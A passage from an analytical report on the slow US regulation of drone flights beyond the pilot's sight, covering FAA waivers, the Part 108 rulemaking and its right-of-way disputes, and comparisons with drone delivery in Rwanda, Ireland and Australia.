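| BVLOS waivers to companies, public safety organizations and individuals | Over 1,000 | Up to December 2025 | GAO |
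| Approvals of BVLOS operations by all routes | 26,870 | 2023 only | McNabb |

AUVSI's figure for 2024 is higher than the auditors' total for all years up to October 2024, so the two must have counted waivers differently. The jump to over 1,000 came after the FAA made waivers easier for public safety agencies to get. Police1 reported, for example, that in November 2024 the FAA introduced a waiver that lets these agencies fly up to a mile BVLOS. Police and fire departments therefore probably account for much of the increase.

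The auditors also looked at how often operators flew without visual observers. A company that has to pay observers to stand along the route loses much of the saving from using a drone. Operators in BEYOND flew fewer than 763 of their 44,000 BVLOS flights, or about 2 percent, without an observer. In two other FAA partnership programmes, companies made 85,753 flights, 94 percent of them BVLOS, and the audit reports none without an observer.

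That zero is hard to reconcile with what the FAA has allowed companies to do. In July 2024 it authorized several operators to fly BVLOS in the same airspace in North Texas, where companies deliver packages. GAO's 2026 report also describes a company with FAA approval for drones that detect other aircraft by ADS-B or sound and steer away on their own. Such a company would have little reason to post observers as well.

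Poor records may explain some of the mismatch. Unmanned Airspace reports that the FAA's data listed one operator's BVLOS flights as having an observer, but the operator told the auditors that the flights had none. If that operator was one of the two participants that dominated BEYOND, the true share of flights without observers could be far above 2 percent. The figures also cover only flights in the partnership programmes, so they may omit deliveries that companies made under their own approvals.

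Individual permissions let companies fly, and by 2023 they were flying a lot. But most companies in the partnership programmes apparently could not yet fly cheaply enough to build a business on these flights.

### Why night flights got a general rule first

In the first two years of Part 107, the FAA granted nearly 2,000 waivers, and General Aviation News (2018) reports that almost 92 percent of them, or about 1,800, allowed flying at night. In January 2021 the FAA issued a rule that ended the need for most of these waivers. Starting that April, pilots could fly at night if they had taken a test or training that covered it and their drone carried a flashing light visible for three miles.

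FAA officials told GAO that they based this rule on lessons from approved waivers, although they couldn't document which lessons they had used. The waivers had at least shown how many operators wanted to fly at night. The FAA could probably have acted sooner, since it had granted about 1,800 night waivers by August 2018 but didn't finish the rule until more than two years later.

BVLOS flights are harder to regulate than night flights. Nearly any drone can fly safely at night with a light and some training for its pilot, but a safe way of avoiding other aircraft depends on the terrain, the local traffic and the equipment. The FAA also had much less experience to draw on, having granted only 23 BVLOS waivers in the period when it granted the 1,800 for night flights. Some of the difference in speed was therefore justified.

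The FAA also made poor use of the evidence it had. Its waiver database had no searchable field for complex operations that had gone through a full safety assessment. When GAO asked for data on individual applications, FAA officials said extracting them would be very challenging. They also could not name a lesson from the pilot programmes that had shaped a finished rule.

The auditors found in 2025 that the data were still of limited use for rulemaking. FAA offices kept separate records, staff entered data by hand, and some operators appeared under the wrong programme. The FAA had also stopped collecting data on social and economic benefits after its rulemaking team decided it no longer needed them. This made the benefits lost to delay much harder to estimate, because the trials were one of the few chances to measure such benefits directly.

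The Department of Transportation takes a more favourable view, stating in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026) that BEYOND's data informed the coming BVLOS rule. It gives no examples. Better evidence comes from North Texas, where the FAA studied whether companies could coordinate their own drone traffic. The FAA cites the results in its proposed rule. That trial was probably more useful than thousands of similar flights elsewhere because it addressed a specific question the rule had to settle.

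The FAA adopted a formal procedure for learning from its drone programmes in April 2024. According to GAO, as of March 2026 the agency was collecting lessons that applicants submitted through its website but was still not analysing its own waiver data for lessons. The waivers and programmes therefore produced some evidence for a rule on flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), but much less than they could have.

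### Certificates for delivery companies

A company that wants to deliver other people's goods BVLOS for payment must become an air carrier under Part 135, a set of rules written for crewed aircraft, because a Part 107 waiver doesn't cover such flights. It first gets exemptions from requirements that make no sense for a drone, such as carrying the flight manual on board, and then goes through the FAA's five-phase certification.

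By September 2022 the FAA had received 48 requests for these certificates and issued four, to Wing, UPS Flight Forward, Amazon and Zipline. It had issued seven in total by the time of its 2026 strategy. McNabb reports that average processing time fell from 2.5 years to between six and eight months.

This large improvement suggests that much of the original wait came from fitting drones into unsuitable rules for the first time. Later applicants could presumably follow exemptions the FAA had already worked out. However, the average covers only companies that got a certificate, not those that gave up or are still waiting. With only seven certificates, one or two difficult applications could change it a lot.

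### Faster permissions and a larger programme in 2026

Section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 lets the FAA waive regulations for drones even where the regulations do not provide for waivers. Previously, operators in such cases needed an exemption, which requires the applicant to show a public benefit and the FAA to give the public a chance to comment. The FAA's *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026), a notice published on April 1, explains how the agency will use the new power. Applicants must still show that the flight would not reduce safety or would be as safe as the rule requires, but they do not have to show that it would benefit the public as a whole.

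The FAA considers four grounds for using the new route, and one can be enough. The first three are that the operation would have little effect on the public, that it serves a valuable but limited purpose such as disaster relief, and that it involves new technology that needs repeated rounds of approval. The fourth is that a waiver would improve safety, for instance by giving a crew more time to prepare after approval.

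Section 927 removes some procedural steps, but the FAA says the safety analysis will be identical. The FAA advises operators to apply for an exemption at least 120 days ahead, so skipping public comment could help a company that wants to test a new part for a few weeks. It will help less if the main obstacle is proving that a drone can avoid other aircraft. Skipping public comment also means that neighbours and other pilots lose a chance to point out a danger the FAA has missed.

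On August 27, 2026, the FAA announced that it would add up to eight governments to BEYOND, doubling the programme's size. Unmanned Airspace reports that the expanded programme will cover flights in controlled airspace and across borders. DroneXL (2026) reports that it will also include flights above 400 feet and larger drones carrying cargo to rural areas. Phase 2 of BEYOND had already begun under the 2024 Act. FAA's *BEYOND Phase II Tabletop Exercise* (2026) describes an April 2026 planning session with FedEx and the Memphis airport authority about flying drones over areas where aircraft taxi.

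New participants should make the experience more varied, as the auditors had asked. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA has also changed its performance targets. Better evidence from Phase 2 will depend more on whether the FAA fixes its records. In 2025 the agency accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including a single searchable store for BVLOS flight data, and planned to carry them out by the end of May 2026.

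### Who could get permission

The pilot programmes gave selected companies a way to work with the FAA that their competitors lacked. sUAS News' *AAAC, and BEYOND, The No-Confidence Game* (2022), a hostile opinion article, complains that businesses outside the Integration Pilot Program had to rewrite their plans around its winners. Taking part also required substantial resources. San Diego stayed out of BEYOND partly because it lacked them, and a small company would presumably have found it even harder to take part.

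Anyone could apply for a waiver, and holders ranged from public universities to energy companies. But a large company can afford to hire specialists and try again after a refusal, while a small one may run out of money first. Large companies seem especially well represented among holders of delivery certificates, since the first four holders included companies owned by Alphabet, UPS and Amazon. This may be partly because delivery networks are expensive to run, whatever the rules.

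Case-by-case permission can reach many operators, as it has in farming. The FAA counts more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators, and by April 2024 its exemptions for farm work covered 38 drone models. Many farmers want to do the same job with similar machines over nearly empty land, so the FAA can reuse its earlier safety analysis. A small company with a new kind of BVLOS flight has no such precedent and must build its own safety case. In 2022 the BVLOS advisory committee asked the FAA to publish standard scenarios for lower-risk flights, with safety measures the agency had already accepted. As of GAO's 2023 report, the FAA had no plans to develop them.

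## The unfinished rule for drones beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA wants to replace waivers for BVLOS flights with a general rule, Part 108, that would make these flights routine. It has been working on the rule since June 2021. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final version was still under White House review at OIRA on December 3, 2026, four days before Congress's deadline. The proposal the FAA published in August 2025 is therefore still the best guide to the rule's content.

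### How the rule got this far

The FAA began by asking a committee of aviation companies, associations and advocacy groups for advice. The committee reported in March 2022 and made 70 recommendations, by Badgi's count in *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026). One recommendation, as GAO describes it, would require drones flying BVLOS to carry equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft. Another would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. In May 2023 the FAA asked the public further technical questions, such as how drones should avoid each other.

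In the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024, Congress gave the agency four months to publish a proposal and 16 months after publication to finish the rule. A draft reached OIRA late that year, but Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that OIRA did not release it before President Biden left office and instead returned it to the FAA. In a June 2025 letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a coalition of business groups was still urging OIRA to finish its review promptly.

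That month President Trump signed an executive order that gave the Department of Transportation 30 days to issue a proposal and, according to Drone Industry Review's *BVLOS NPRM Moves Toward Final Rule as Deadline Looms* (2025), 240 days to issue a final rule. The FAA published the proposal on August 7, a month after the order's deadline and nearly 11 months after the Act's. The delay also pushed the Act's deadline for the final rule from January 2026 to December 2026.

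The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration, which wrote the security provisions, refused to extend the 60-day comment period, citing the executive order. About 3,100 comments arrived. On January 28, 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period for 14 days on the most disputed questions, so the earlier refusal probably saved little time. OIRA began reviewing the final rule on July 10. By December 3 the review had taken 146 days, although the normal limit is 120 days even with an extension.

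### Permits, certificates and traffic services

Under the proposal, companies would need either a permit or a certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The FAA could promptly issue permits for lower-risk operations, which would face limits on fleet size and drone weight. Riskier operations would need a certificate, and the FAA would review those applicants thoroughly and supervise them more closely afterwards. They would also have to run a training programme and a formal system for managing safety risks.

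The choice also depends on how many people live under the flight path. The FAA would sort land into five categories, from remote areas (Category 1) to the centres of major cities (Category 5). According to the law firm Pillsbury, a permit would cover flights only up to Category 3. All operators would have to keep away from large open-air gatherings. They would also need FAA approval for their flight area, and would have to state its boundaries and the rough number of daily flights.

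Part 108 would make the company responsible for a flight, instead of the pilot as under Part 107. The company would appoint an operations supervisor, who answers for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot certificate. Furchtgott-Roth (2025), an economist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supports this change because staff on the ground can get more help and supervision than a pilot in the air.

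Companies called automated data service providers would help keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) explains that such a provider currently needs an FAA letter of acceptance for specific waivers or exemptions. A companion rule, Part 146, would certify the providers themselves. AOPA (2025), the private pilots' association, published a request on behalf of crewed-aviation groups for the FAA to audit providers and prohibit conflicts of interest. The request deserves to be taken seriously, partly because a drone operator could be its own provider. The FAA's evidence that the industry can largely govern itself comes from the trial in North Texas, where companies had committed to a common technical standard, but companies that volunteer for a trial are probably more careful than some that would come later.

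FAA (2025) calls the whole proposal performance-based, meaning that it sets the required result and leaves the method open. That describes the aircraft design provisions fairly well. A manufacturer would test its drone against industry standards accepted by the FAA instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate. DLA Piper's *FAA Proposes Comprehensive BVLOS UAS Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the manufacturer would then declare that the drone complied. Traffic services would also have to meet industry standards.

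Other parts are prescriptive, meaning they specify how something must be done. Drones would generally have to stay below 400 feet and fly no faster than 87 knots, about 100 miles an hour. They could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their cargo, 24 times the Part 107 limit. The proposal also requires automated flight controls, with no manual control "necessary or available". Furchtgott-Roth objects that most BVLOS flights still need a good deal of human guidance, and that Congress told the FAA to write standards for remote pilots.

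The FAA's proposed rule could ground some flights that the agency now allows. Zoldi reports in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* that speakers at an industry meeting saw a substantial gap between the operations the FAA has approved and those the proposal would permit. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FAA would also stop issuing new Part 107 waivers for BVLOS flights, and drone associations found no clear way for current waiver holders to move to the new system.

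### Who has to give way

Drones flying under Part 107 must give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in many places. An aircraft can broadcast using ADS-B or another approved device, which the FAA hopes will be cheap and portable. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), which reopened the comment period, sets out the exceptions.

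| Where a drone and a crewed aircraft meet | Crewed aircraft is broadcasting | Crewed aircraft is not broadcasting |
|---|---|---|
| Most low-altitude airspace | Drone gives way | Crewed aircraft gives way |
| Crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Class B or C airspace, around busier airports | Drone gives way | Drone gives way and must detect the aircraft itself |
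| Over a Category 5 area | Drone gives way | Drone gives way and must detect the aircraft itself |

Suppose a crop duster without ADS-B is spraying a field while a drone inspects a nearby pipeline. Today the drone has to keep clear of the crop duster, but under the proposal the crop duster's pilot would have to keep clear of the drone, unless the pilot carried an approved device. The exception for Class B and C airspace would not help much, because nearly all crewed aircraft there must already broadcast their position.

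Drone operators argue that a drone cannot avoid an aircraft it cannot detect. Some commenters told the FAA that equipment to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position would be prohibitively expensive, and that nobody had adequately proved that it improves safety. Others thought the only workable solution was to require all crewed aircraft to broadcast their position at low altitude. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost to pilots.

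Furchtgott-Roth argues that conflicts should be rare anyway. Drones would stay below 400 feet, while crewed aircraft must normally keep at least 500 feet above people and structures, or 1,000 feet above obstacles in cities. But that minimum offers little protection over an empty field, and organizations that GAO interviewed said helicopters, small planes, gliders and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet. The comment's better argument is that drones could replace some dangerous crewed flights. American agricultural aircraft had 60 accidents in 2024, 13 of them fatal, so using drones for some of the spraying would improve safety.

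Pilots' groups doubt that pilots could give way to drones, because a small drone is hard to see from a moving aircraft. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warns that many provisions would "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". This isn't simply hostility to drones, since the association represents 1,082 drone operators as well as 1,560 operators of crewed aircraft, according to its *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025).

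The exception for airports also leaves gaps. The Experimental Aircraft Association, in an analysis that General Aviation News summarizes, points out that many private airstrips are not on charts and that seaplanes often land far from an official base. It wants airstrip owners to have an easy way to tell drone operators where their airstrips are. But it welcomes the FAA's proposal not to set aside separate airspace for drones, and it accepts that BVLOS flights are coming because their economic benefits are too large to ignore.

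More than half of the comments discussed right of way. Some said that rules that vary by location would confuse pilots. A smaller group argued that drones should bear more of the burden of fitting into the airspace. The FAA replied in its notice that these commenters had offered no solution to the practical problems.

Pilots seem to have the stronger argument for now. The FAA told GAO that the committee's similar recommendation did not account for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and military aircraft that fly with it switched off, and that these aircraft's ability to give way was a problem. The same objection applies to the FAA's own proposal. If neither aircraft can detect the other, a right-of-way rule mostly decides who is to blame after a collision. The people in the crewed aircraft also have far more to lose than the company operating the drone.

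### What drones can detect, and what is missing

GAO's February 2026 report compares the equipment available to drones. ADS-B broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position, updated at least once a second. A drone operator can receive the signal miles away, early enough to change course. But hills can block it at low altitude, and jamming or false GPS signals can make it useless.

Other sensors can find aircraft that are not broadcasting, but each has weaknesses. Cameras can look in every direction, but clouds can obscure their view, and birds are hard to tell from aircraft. Microphones detect aircraft by the sound of engines and propellers. They work best in quiet, remote places, since wind and traffic interfere with them. Ground radar works at night, but it can have a short range and is hard to move, which ties the operator to one area.

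Pilots' groups want every drone to combine ADS-B with one of these sensors. The sensor would detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position and back up ADS-B if it failed. One drone organization replied that the extra weight could make a collision worse. GAO did not test any of the equipment and based these comparisons mainly on interviews with about two dozen organizations, many of which had a stake in the answer. The interviews can't establish whether better detection would outweigh the added damage from a heavier drone.

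Pilots of crewed aircraft also lack a practical way to detect drones. The FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting by ADS-B because large numbers of them could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. Drones broadcast a signal called Remote ID, but the FAA designed it to help police find operators. In one study GAO describes, some Remote ID beacons had enough range for a pilot to avoid the drone, but others that also met FAA standards had only a fraction of that range.

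The FAA's long-term goal is an airspace where every aircraft shares its position electronically, with the first parts working by about 2035. This will require new technology for drones and crewed aircraft to communicate with each other. GAO found that the FAA had not worked out who would develop it or set technical milestones. The FAA's roadmap lists no milestones for detect-and-avoid technology after 2026. Officials said they had limited resources and had used them on the BVLOS rule and on waivers. The Department of Transportation agreed with GAO's recommendation to set out specific actions, costs and responsibilities.

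A cheap portable beacon for crewed aircraft could help much sooner. Gliders and ultralights often have no electrical system to power ordinary ADS-B. The FAA had already written standards for a simpler beacon, but no manufacturer produced it, partly because of the cost. In May and June 2024 the agency tested prototype portable ADS-B devices. Signal strength depended on where the pilot mounted the device, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and losses from these factors could multiply. Some pilots also don't want to broadcast because the authorities could track them, for example to enforce noise limits.

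The proposal would let pilots keep their right of way by using a suitable device. In January 2026, five months after publishing it, the FAA was still asking the public whether such devices were on sale and how soon manufacturers could supply them. It also asked whether the devices could keep pilots anonymous.

### The risk of choosing a technology too early

There is a reasonable argument for waiting. Transportation officials told GAO in December 2025 that ADS-B alone is not reliable enough for avoiding collisions with drones, and the department is studying whether mobile phone networks could help aircraft avoid them more cheaply and securely. If the FAA builds Part 108 around ADS-B now, pilots and drone companies may buy equipment that becomes obsolete, or resist replacing it when a better system is available.

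At listening sessions the FAA held in January 2026, some companies asked for performance-based requirements that do not depend on a particular technology, because drones are changing quickly. This would work for a drone's own sensors, which companies can improve independently, but it works less well for broadcasting, since a pilot's beacon only helps if the drone's receiver can read it. Somebody has to choose a common signal, although the FAA could schedule a review of that choice.

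A hurried rule could also favour established companies if they write most of the industry standards, since large companies can more easily spare engineers for standards committees. But the waiver system already favours them. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* blames this system of individual approvals for slowing innovation, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy makes much the same complaint in the FAA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Proposed Rule*. A permit with published conditions would probably help small companies more than another year of waivers, if the standards are not too expensive to meet.

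### Where five and a half years went

The dates allow a rough division of the time, although several causes often overlapped.

| Period | Length | What happened | Main reason for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 to March 2022 | 9 months | Committee prepared its advice | Technical questions and who bears the risk |
| March 2022 to late 2024 | About 33 months | FAA drafted the proposal, asked for comments and tested devices | Technical questions, at least in part |
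| Late 2024 to August 2025 | About 8 months | OIRA returned the draft, and the new administration prepared its proposal | Administrative delay |
| August to October 2025 | 2 months | First comment period | Ordinary procedure |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 4 months | FAA considered comments, held listening sessions and reopened the comment period | Who bears the risk, and missing devices |
| February to July 2026 | 5 months | FAA prepared the final rule | Probably a mixture |
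| July to early December 2026 | 5 months | OIRA reviewed the final rule | Administrative delay, perhaps with disputes behind it |

About 13 of the 66 months look mainly administrative, and even a prompt review would have used some of them. Technical uncertainty doesn't seem enough to explain the longest period, the 33 months of drafting. The FAA didn't test portable devices until 2024, two years after the committee proposed making right of way depend on broadcasting. It already knew in 2022 that many low-flying aircraft had no ADS-B, so it could have started testing then. The later argument over who bears the risk was also predictable from the committee's report.

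The FAA could probably have written a separate rule for the easier flights while the dispute continued. A drone inspecting a power line can stay close to the wires, where crewed aircraft rarely fly, so a rule for such flights would not have needed a new beacon or a general decision on right of way. Deliveries across open country are harder, and some of the delay in allowing them was justified.

Even after publishing the final rule, the FAA would still have to accept industry standards, approve traffic services and process applications, so routine flights would not start everywhere at once. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* in November 2026 described the coming rule as a starting point for reaching commercial scale.

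## Drone delivery in countries that allowed it earlier

Rwanda, Australia and Ireland had regular drone deliveries while most American companies were still waiting for permission to fly beyond the pilot's sight. Their experience is the best available evidence of what an earlier American rule would have brought. In Rwanda, drones cut blood delivery times to hospitals by more than an hour. In Australia and Ireland, the best-known companies delivering takeaways and groceries stopped in 2026 to concentrate on other markets, mainly the United States.

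### Blood deliveries in Rwanda

Rwanda started with one company and one use when its government signed an agreement in 2016 with Zipline, a Californian drone company, to fly blood to rural hospitals, according to CILT(UK)'s *Rwanda signs agreement with Zipline to use drones* (2016). The country's aviation authority wrote drone regulations that year and let Zipline advance through test phases, with flight data supporting each step, as The New Times describes. The authority also set no-fly zones around airports and other sensitive sites, as Hetzler (2017) explained for Zipline.

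Rwanda's national drone delivery service opened on 14 October 2016, with funding from Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, among others. Gavi's *Rwanda launches world's first national drone delivery service powered by Zipline* (2016) describes a plan for up to 150 flights a day to 21 facilities in the western half of the country. Rwanda introduced a broader performance-based framework in January 2018, which opened testing to other companies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Revamping drone regulations for innovation and safety*. Both Rwanda and the FAA began with individual permissions, but Rwanda's first one covered the kind of long flight that the FAA found hardest to approve.

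Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda is using drones to improve health care* describes how Zipline's drones deliver blood products to Rwandan hospitals. The national blood bank restocks Zipline's drone ports two or three times a week. A hospital phones or texts an order, staff pack it in under ten minutes, and the drone drops the package at a set spot and flies back. The order arrives in 15 minutes to an hour. The drones carry red blood cells, which hospitals also keep in stock. They also carry platelets, plasma and a clotting product called cryoprecipitate, which Rwandan hospitals cannot store.

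Before the drones, hospital staff had to drive to a regional blood bank and back, often on unpaved roads, and a typical trip took two hours. Drones would help much less at a hospital with a good road and a full blood store.

Nisingizwe and colleagues evaluated the service in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022, using Zipline's records of 12,733 blood orders from March 2017 to December 2019. Of these orders, 43 percent were emergencies, and for those the study compared drone delivery times with estimated times by road. UBC News' *Drones get blood to patients faster* (2022) reports an average saving of 79 minutes. The average drone delivery took just under 50 minutes, including packing. Average savings at individual hospitals ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, depending on distance and road conditions.

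To measure waste, the researchers used monthly records from 20 facilities between 2015 and 2019 to check whether the number of expired blood units departed from its earlier trend once the drones arrived. About 7 fewer units expired each month, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2 to 12. After a year, the reduction was 67 percent.

Nobody timed the road trips in the study, so the 79-minute saving rests on driving times estimated by the regional blood centre. A second comparison, using Google Maps, gave a saving of 98 minutes, but the review *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use* shows that it left out the time to prepare the drone's load. Both savings are large, so the estimates would have to be badly wrong to overturn the result. The finding on waste is weaker. It compares hospitals with their own past, so any other improvement in the blood supply at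 that time could explain part of the fall. The 67 percent is also a share of a small number. Seven units a month is about 85 a year, apparently across all 20 facilities, which were ordering blood by drone some 380 times a month.

The review *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa* points out that faster delivery only matters if it changes what happens to patients or stocks. Jeon and colleagues tested this in *Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, a second peer-reviewed study of Rwanda. Among patients at hospitals with drone deliveries, deaths from heavy bleeding after childbirth fell by 51 percent and deaths from trauma by 30 percent. Wasted blood fell by 40 percent, a smaller drop than in the first study.

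Halving deaths seems a very large effect for a change in how blood is delivered, and it would be good to see another team reproduce it. But the pattern across hospitals supports the result. Survival improved most at the hospitals closest to the drone ports, where blood arrives soonest, and waste fell most at the farthest ones, which presumably had the strongest reasons to hoard blood before drone delivery began.

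Neither study shows whether the drones were worth their cost. The 2016 announcement promised deliveries for less than the price of a motorbike trip. We Are Tech Africa's *Rwanda Expands Zipline Partnership to Build National Drone Network* reports a $61 million contract from December 2022, with a target of nearly 2 million deliveries by 2029. If that contract pays for the deliveries, they cost at least $30 each, which could be a good price for urgent blood but would be far too much for a sandwich. WeeTracker's *Rwanda Expands Drone Delivery Nationwide, Now Includes Groceries* reports that the US State Department also awarded Zipline $150 million in late 2025 to build its African network, while African governments pay fees for the flights.

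### European categories and Irish neighbours

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk, not by whether somebody is paying for them. Its common rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), set up three categories:

| Category | Risk | What the operator needs before flying |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Lowest | No authorization or declaration for the flight |
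| Specific | Higher | A risk assessment and an authorization from the national authority, or a declaration for certain standard operations |
| Certified | Highest | A certified drone, a certified operator and, where applicable, a licensed pilot |

The rules applied from 31 December 2020, six months later than planned because of COVID-19, according to *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. From then on, a European photographer could use the open category whether or not a client was paying. American companies had needed individual permission for paid flights until Part 107 took effect in 2016. Delivery companies gained less, because flights beyond the pilot's sight normally fall into the specific category, where a company still has to get its own authorization. The company does have a published method for assessing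 the risk, which American waiver applicants lacked.

Several observers expected these rules to put Europe ahead. Portuese (2024) argues in *Navigating the Skies of Regulation and Innovation* that uniform rules gave European drone companies clarity and stability, while American ones faced a reactive system and lawsuits. In a September 2024 headline on its *drone deliveries* page, Fortune credited Europe's "drone-friendly regulations" for the Irish delivery company Manna's lead over its American rivals.

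Less than two years later, Manna grounded its Irish service, which had made more than 300,000 deliveries in seven years. Manna (2026) blamed the lack of a national policy for drone delivery, which left local councils to decide on each of its hubs. Aviation law did not stop the service. The Irish Examiner's *Manna refused permission to retain its Dublin drone delivery hub* reports that Fingal, a council in the Dublin area, refused permission for three hubs, one each in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 case, the council found that, without sufficient evidence to the contrary, the hub caused "serious noise pollution". A second council refused permission for a hub in Dundrum in June 2026, after 216 public submissions (Corry, 2026, *Bobby Healy’s Manna Drones refused permission for aerial delivery hub in Dundrum*).

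Manna has put complaints at one for every 500 deliveries, according to The Irish Times' *Manna announces 'strategic pause' that grounds drone deliveries in Ireland* (2026). Even a low rate matters, because a drone disturbs everyone along its route to bring groceries to one household. Complaints also seem to have grown faster than deliveries. The Irish Examiner's *Drone delivery firm Manna sees record year with number of deliveries doubling* reports that the company received 35 complaints in the year to February 2025 and that the number later reached 150, while deliveries roughly doubled.

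Manna has a point that a rule was missing, but the missing rule was about planning. Early approval from the aviation authority let the company build its service, but it flew from at least one of the refused hubs before it had planning permission, so neighbours could still stop it. Manna also lost €16.9 million in 2024, even though its delivery revenue rose more than sixfold. Moving abroad may not solve the noise problem. By August 2026, residents of Tulsa, Oklahoma, were also worried about Manna's drones, according to The Irish Times' *From Blanchardstown to Oklahoma* (2026).

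### Wing's seven years in Australia

Australia's aviation regulator allowed Wing, Alphabet's drone company, to open a public delivery service in Canberra in April 2019. *Google's Wing drones approved to make public deliveries in Australia* describes a launch to about 100 homes after an 18-month trial with 3,000 deliveries. Wing also needed planning and noise approvals. By 2022 it was making more than 1,000 deliveries a day in Logan, a city near Brisbane, according to *Wing Drone Delivery*, a company presentation (Raju, 2026).

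Growth then seems to have stalled. In 2023, the year Wing left Canberra, its Australian manager put deliveries at around 1,000 a day for the whole country. Nelson (2026) reports in *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations* that Wing ended its remaining service there in January 2026. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on growing demand in the United States.

A company closing a service would rather cite strong demand elsewhere than weak demand where it is closing, so the explanation deserves some suspicion. But restrictive aviation rules are unlikely to have caused the closure. Australia let one Wing pilot oversee up to 50 drones. The limit under Wing's American air carrier certificate was 32, although the FAA allowed 100 for its flights under Part 107. Wing left Australia, where the rules were at least comparable, for the United States, which has more than ten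 times as many people.

### How American deliveries compare

There is no official count of American drone deliveries, and the companies' own figures overlap because Wing and Zipline both fly for Walmart.

| Service | Deliveries | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline, blood orders in Rwanda | 12,733 | March 2017 to December 2019 | Nisingizwe and colleagues |
| Wing, Australia | About 1,000 a day | 2023 | Nelson |
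| Manna, Ireland | Over 300,000 | Seven years to June 2026 | Manna |
| Walmart, United States | Nearly 2 million | Up to August 2026 | Sataua |
| Amazon, mainly United States | Hundreds of thousands | January to August 2026 | Sataua |
| Wing, worldwide | Over 800,000 | Up to May 2026 | Raju |
| Zipline, worldwide | 2.5 million | Up to July 2026 | Popa |

Most of the American figures come from *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (Sataua, 2026), and Zipline's total comes from *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026). Walmart announced its first million drone deliveries only in May 2026, so it must have made fewer than a million in 2025. Surprisingly, it then added almost another million in about three months, or roughly 10,000 a day. Zipline makes a delivery every 20 seconds worldwide, or about 4,300 a day, so other operators,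 mainly Wing, would have to make more than half of Walmart's deliveries.

If Walmart's figures are right, the United States now has far more drone deliveries than Australia or Ireland ever had, but it also has about 340 million people. Ten thousand deliveries a day is 29 per million Americans, compared with 37 per million Australians in 2023, when Wing made 1,000 a day there. Adding Amazon's deliveries would narrow or close the gap. Americans therefore took until about 2026 to reach the level of service that Australians had three years earlier.

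Drones still deliver far fewer packages than vans. Amazon delivers nearly 20 million packages a day in the United States, and its drones carried fewer than one in 4,000 of them in 2026. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted in 2013 that drone deliveries could begin within four or five years. Regulation was one reason they took longer, but Sataua also mentions technical setbacks and noise complaints, which an earlier rule would not have prevented.

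### Why the comparison cannot isolate the rules

The countries that allowed drone delivery early had their own reasons. Rwanda had slow roads, a government willing to buy the service and foreign donors willing to support it. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what American hospitals lost by waiting. Hummy Song, who co-wrote the study, told Knowledge at Wharton that many American hospitals with a reliable blood supply may not need drones for blood, though she thought drones could help rural areas that have lost their clinics.

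It is also hard to say when a country "allowed" drone delivery. The FAA gave Wing an air carrier certificate in 2019, the same year Australia approved Wing's public service. After that, the United States and Australia differed in how many drones a pilot could oversee, where Wing could fly and how long each change took to approve. They also differed in wages, housing and shopping habits, any of which could affect demand. With so few countries, and the same two or three companies in several of them, no statistical method could separate these causes.

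Some of the growth in American drone delivery in 2026 probably depended on what companies had learned abroad. Zipline had operated in Rwanda for years before it began to expand quickly in American cities, and Wing ran its first large residential service in Logan, Australia. If every country had waited as long as the United States, American customers would probably have waited even longer, so the quick catch-up makes the delay look less harmful than it was.

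Even so, services abroad show that drones were ready by 2016. Zipline was flying blood over long distances that year, when the FAA was just beginning to allow routine commercial flights within sight of the pilot. The foreign services also show that early permission is not enough to create a large and lasting industry, since Manna and Wing both had it and left. American deliveries grew rapidly in 2026 under individual approvals, before the FAA had finished Part 108. For the biggest companies, market size seems to have mattered more than a general rule.

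The harm from the American delay therefore depends heavily on what the drones would have carried. For parcels and takeaways, customers went without somewhat faster delivery for a few years, and their neighbours avoided the noise. The harm was much greater for any patient who urgently needed medical supplies that were a long drive away, but nobody seems to have counted how many Americans were in that position.

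## What the accident record says about harm prevented

Most commercial drone flights were illegal in the United States before 2016, but the restrictions probably prevented very few collisions. Hobbyists flew similar drones during that time, and by March 2016 none of their quadcopters had hit a crewed aircraft in American airspace. There is much less evidence about flights beyond the pilot's sight, because few companies have made them without observers. In both cases, a low accident count could mean that drones are safe or just that few flew, so it is only informative when compared with the amount of flying.

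### Sightings and near misses

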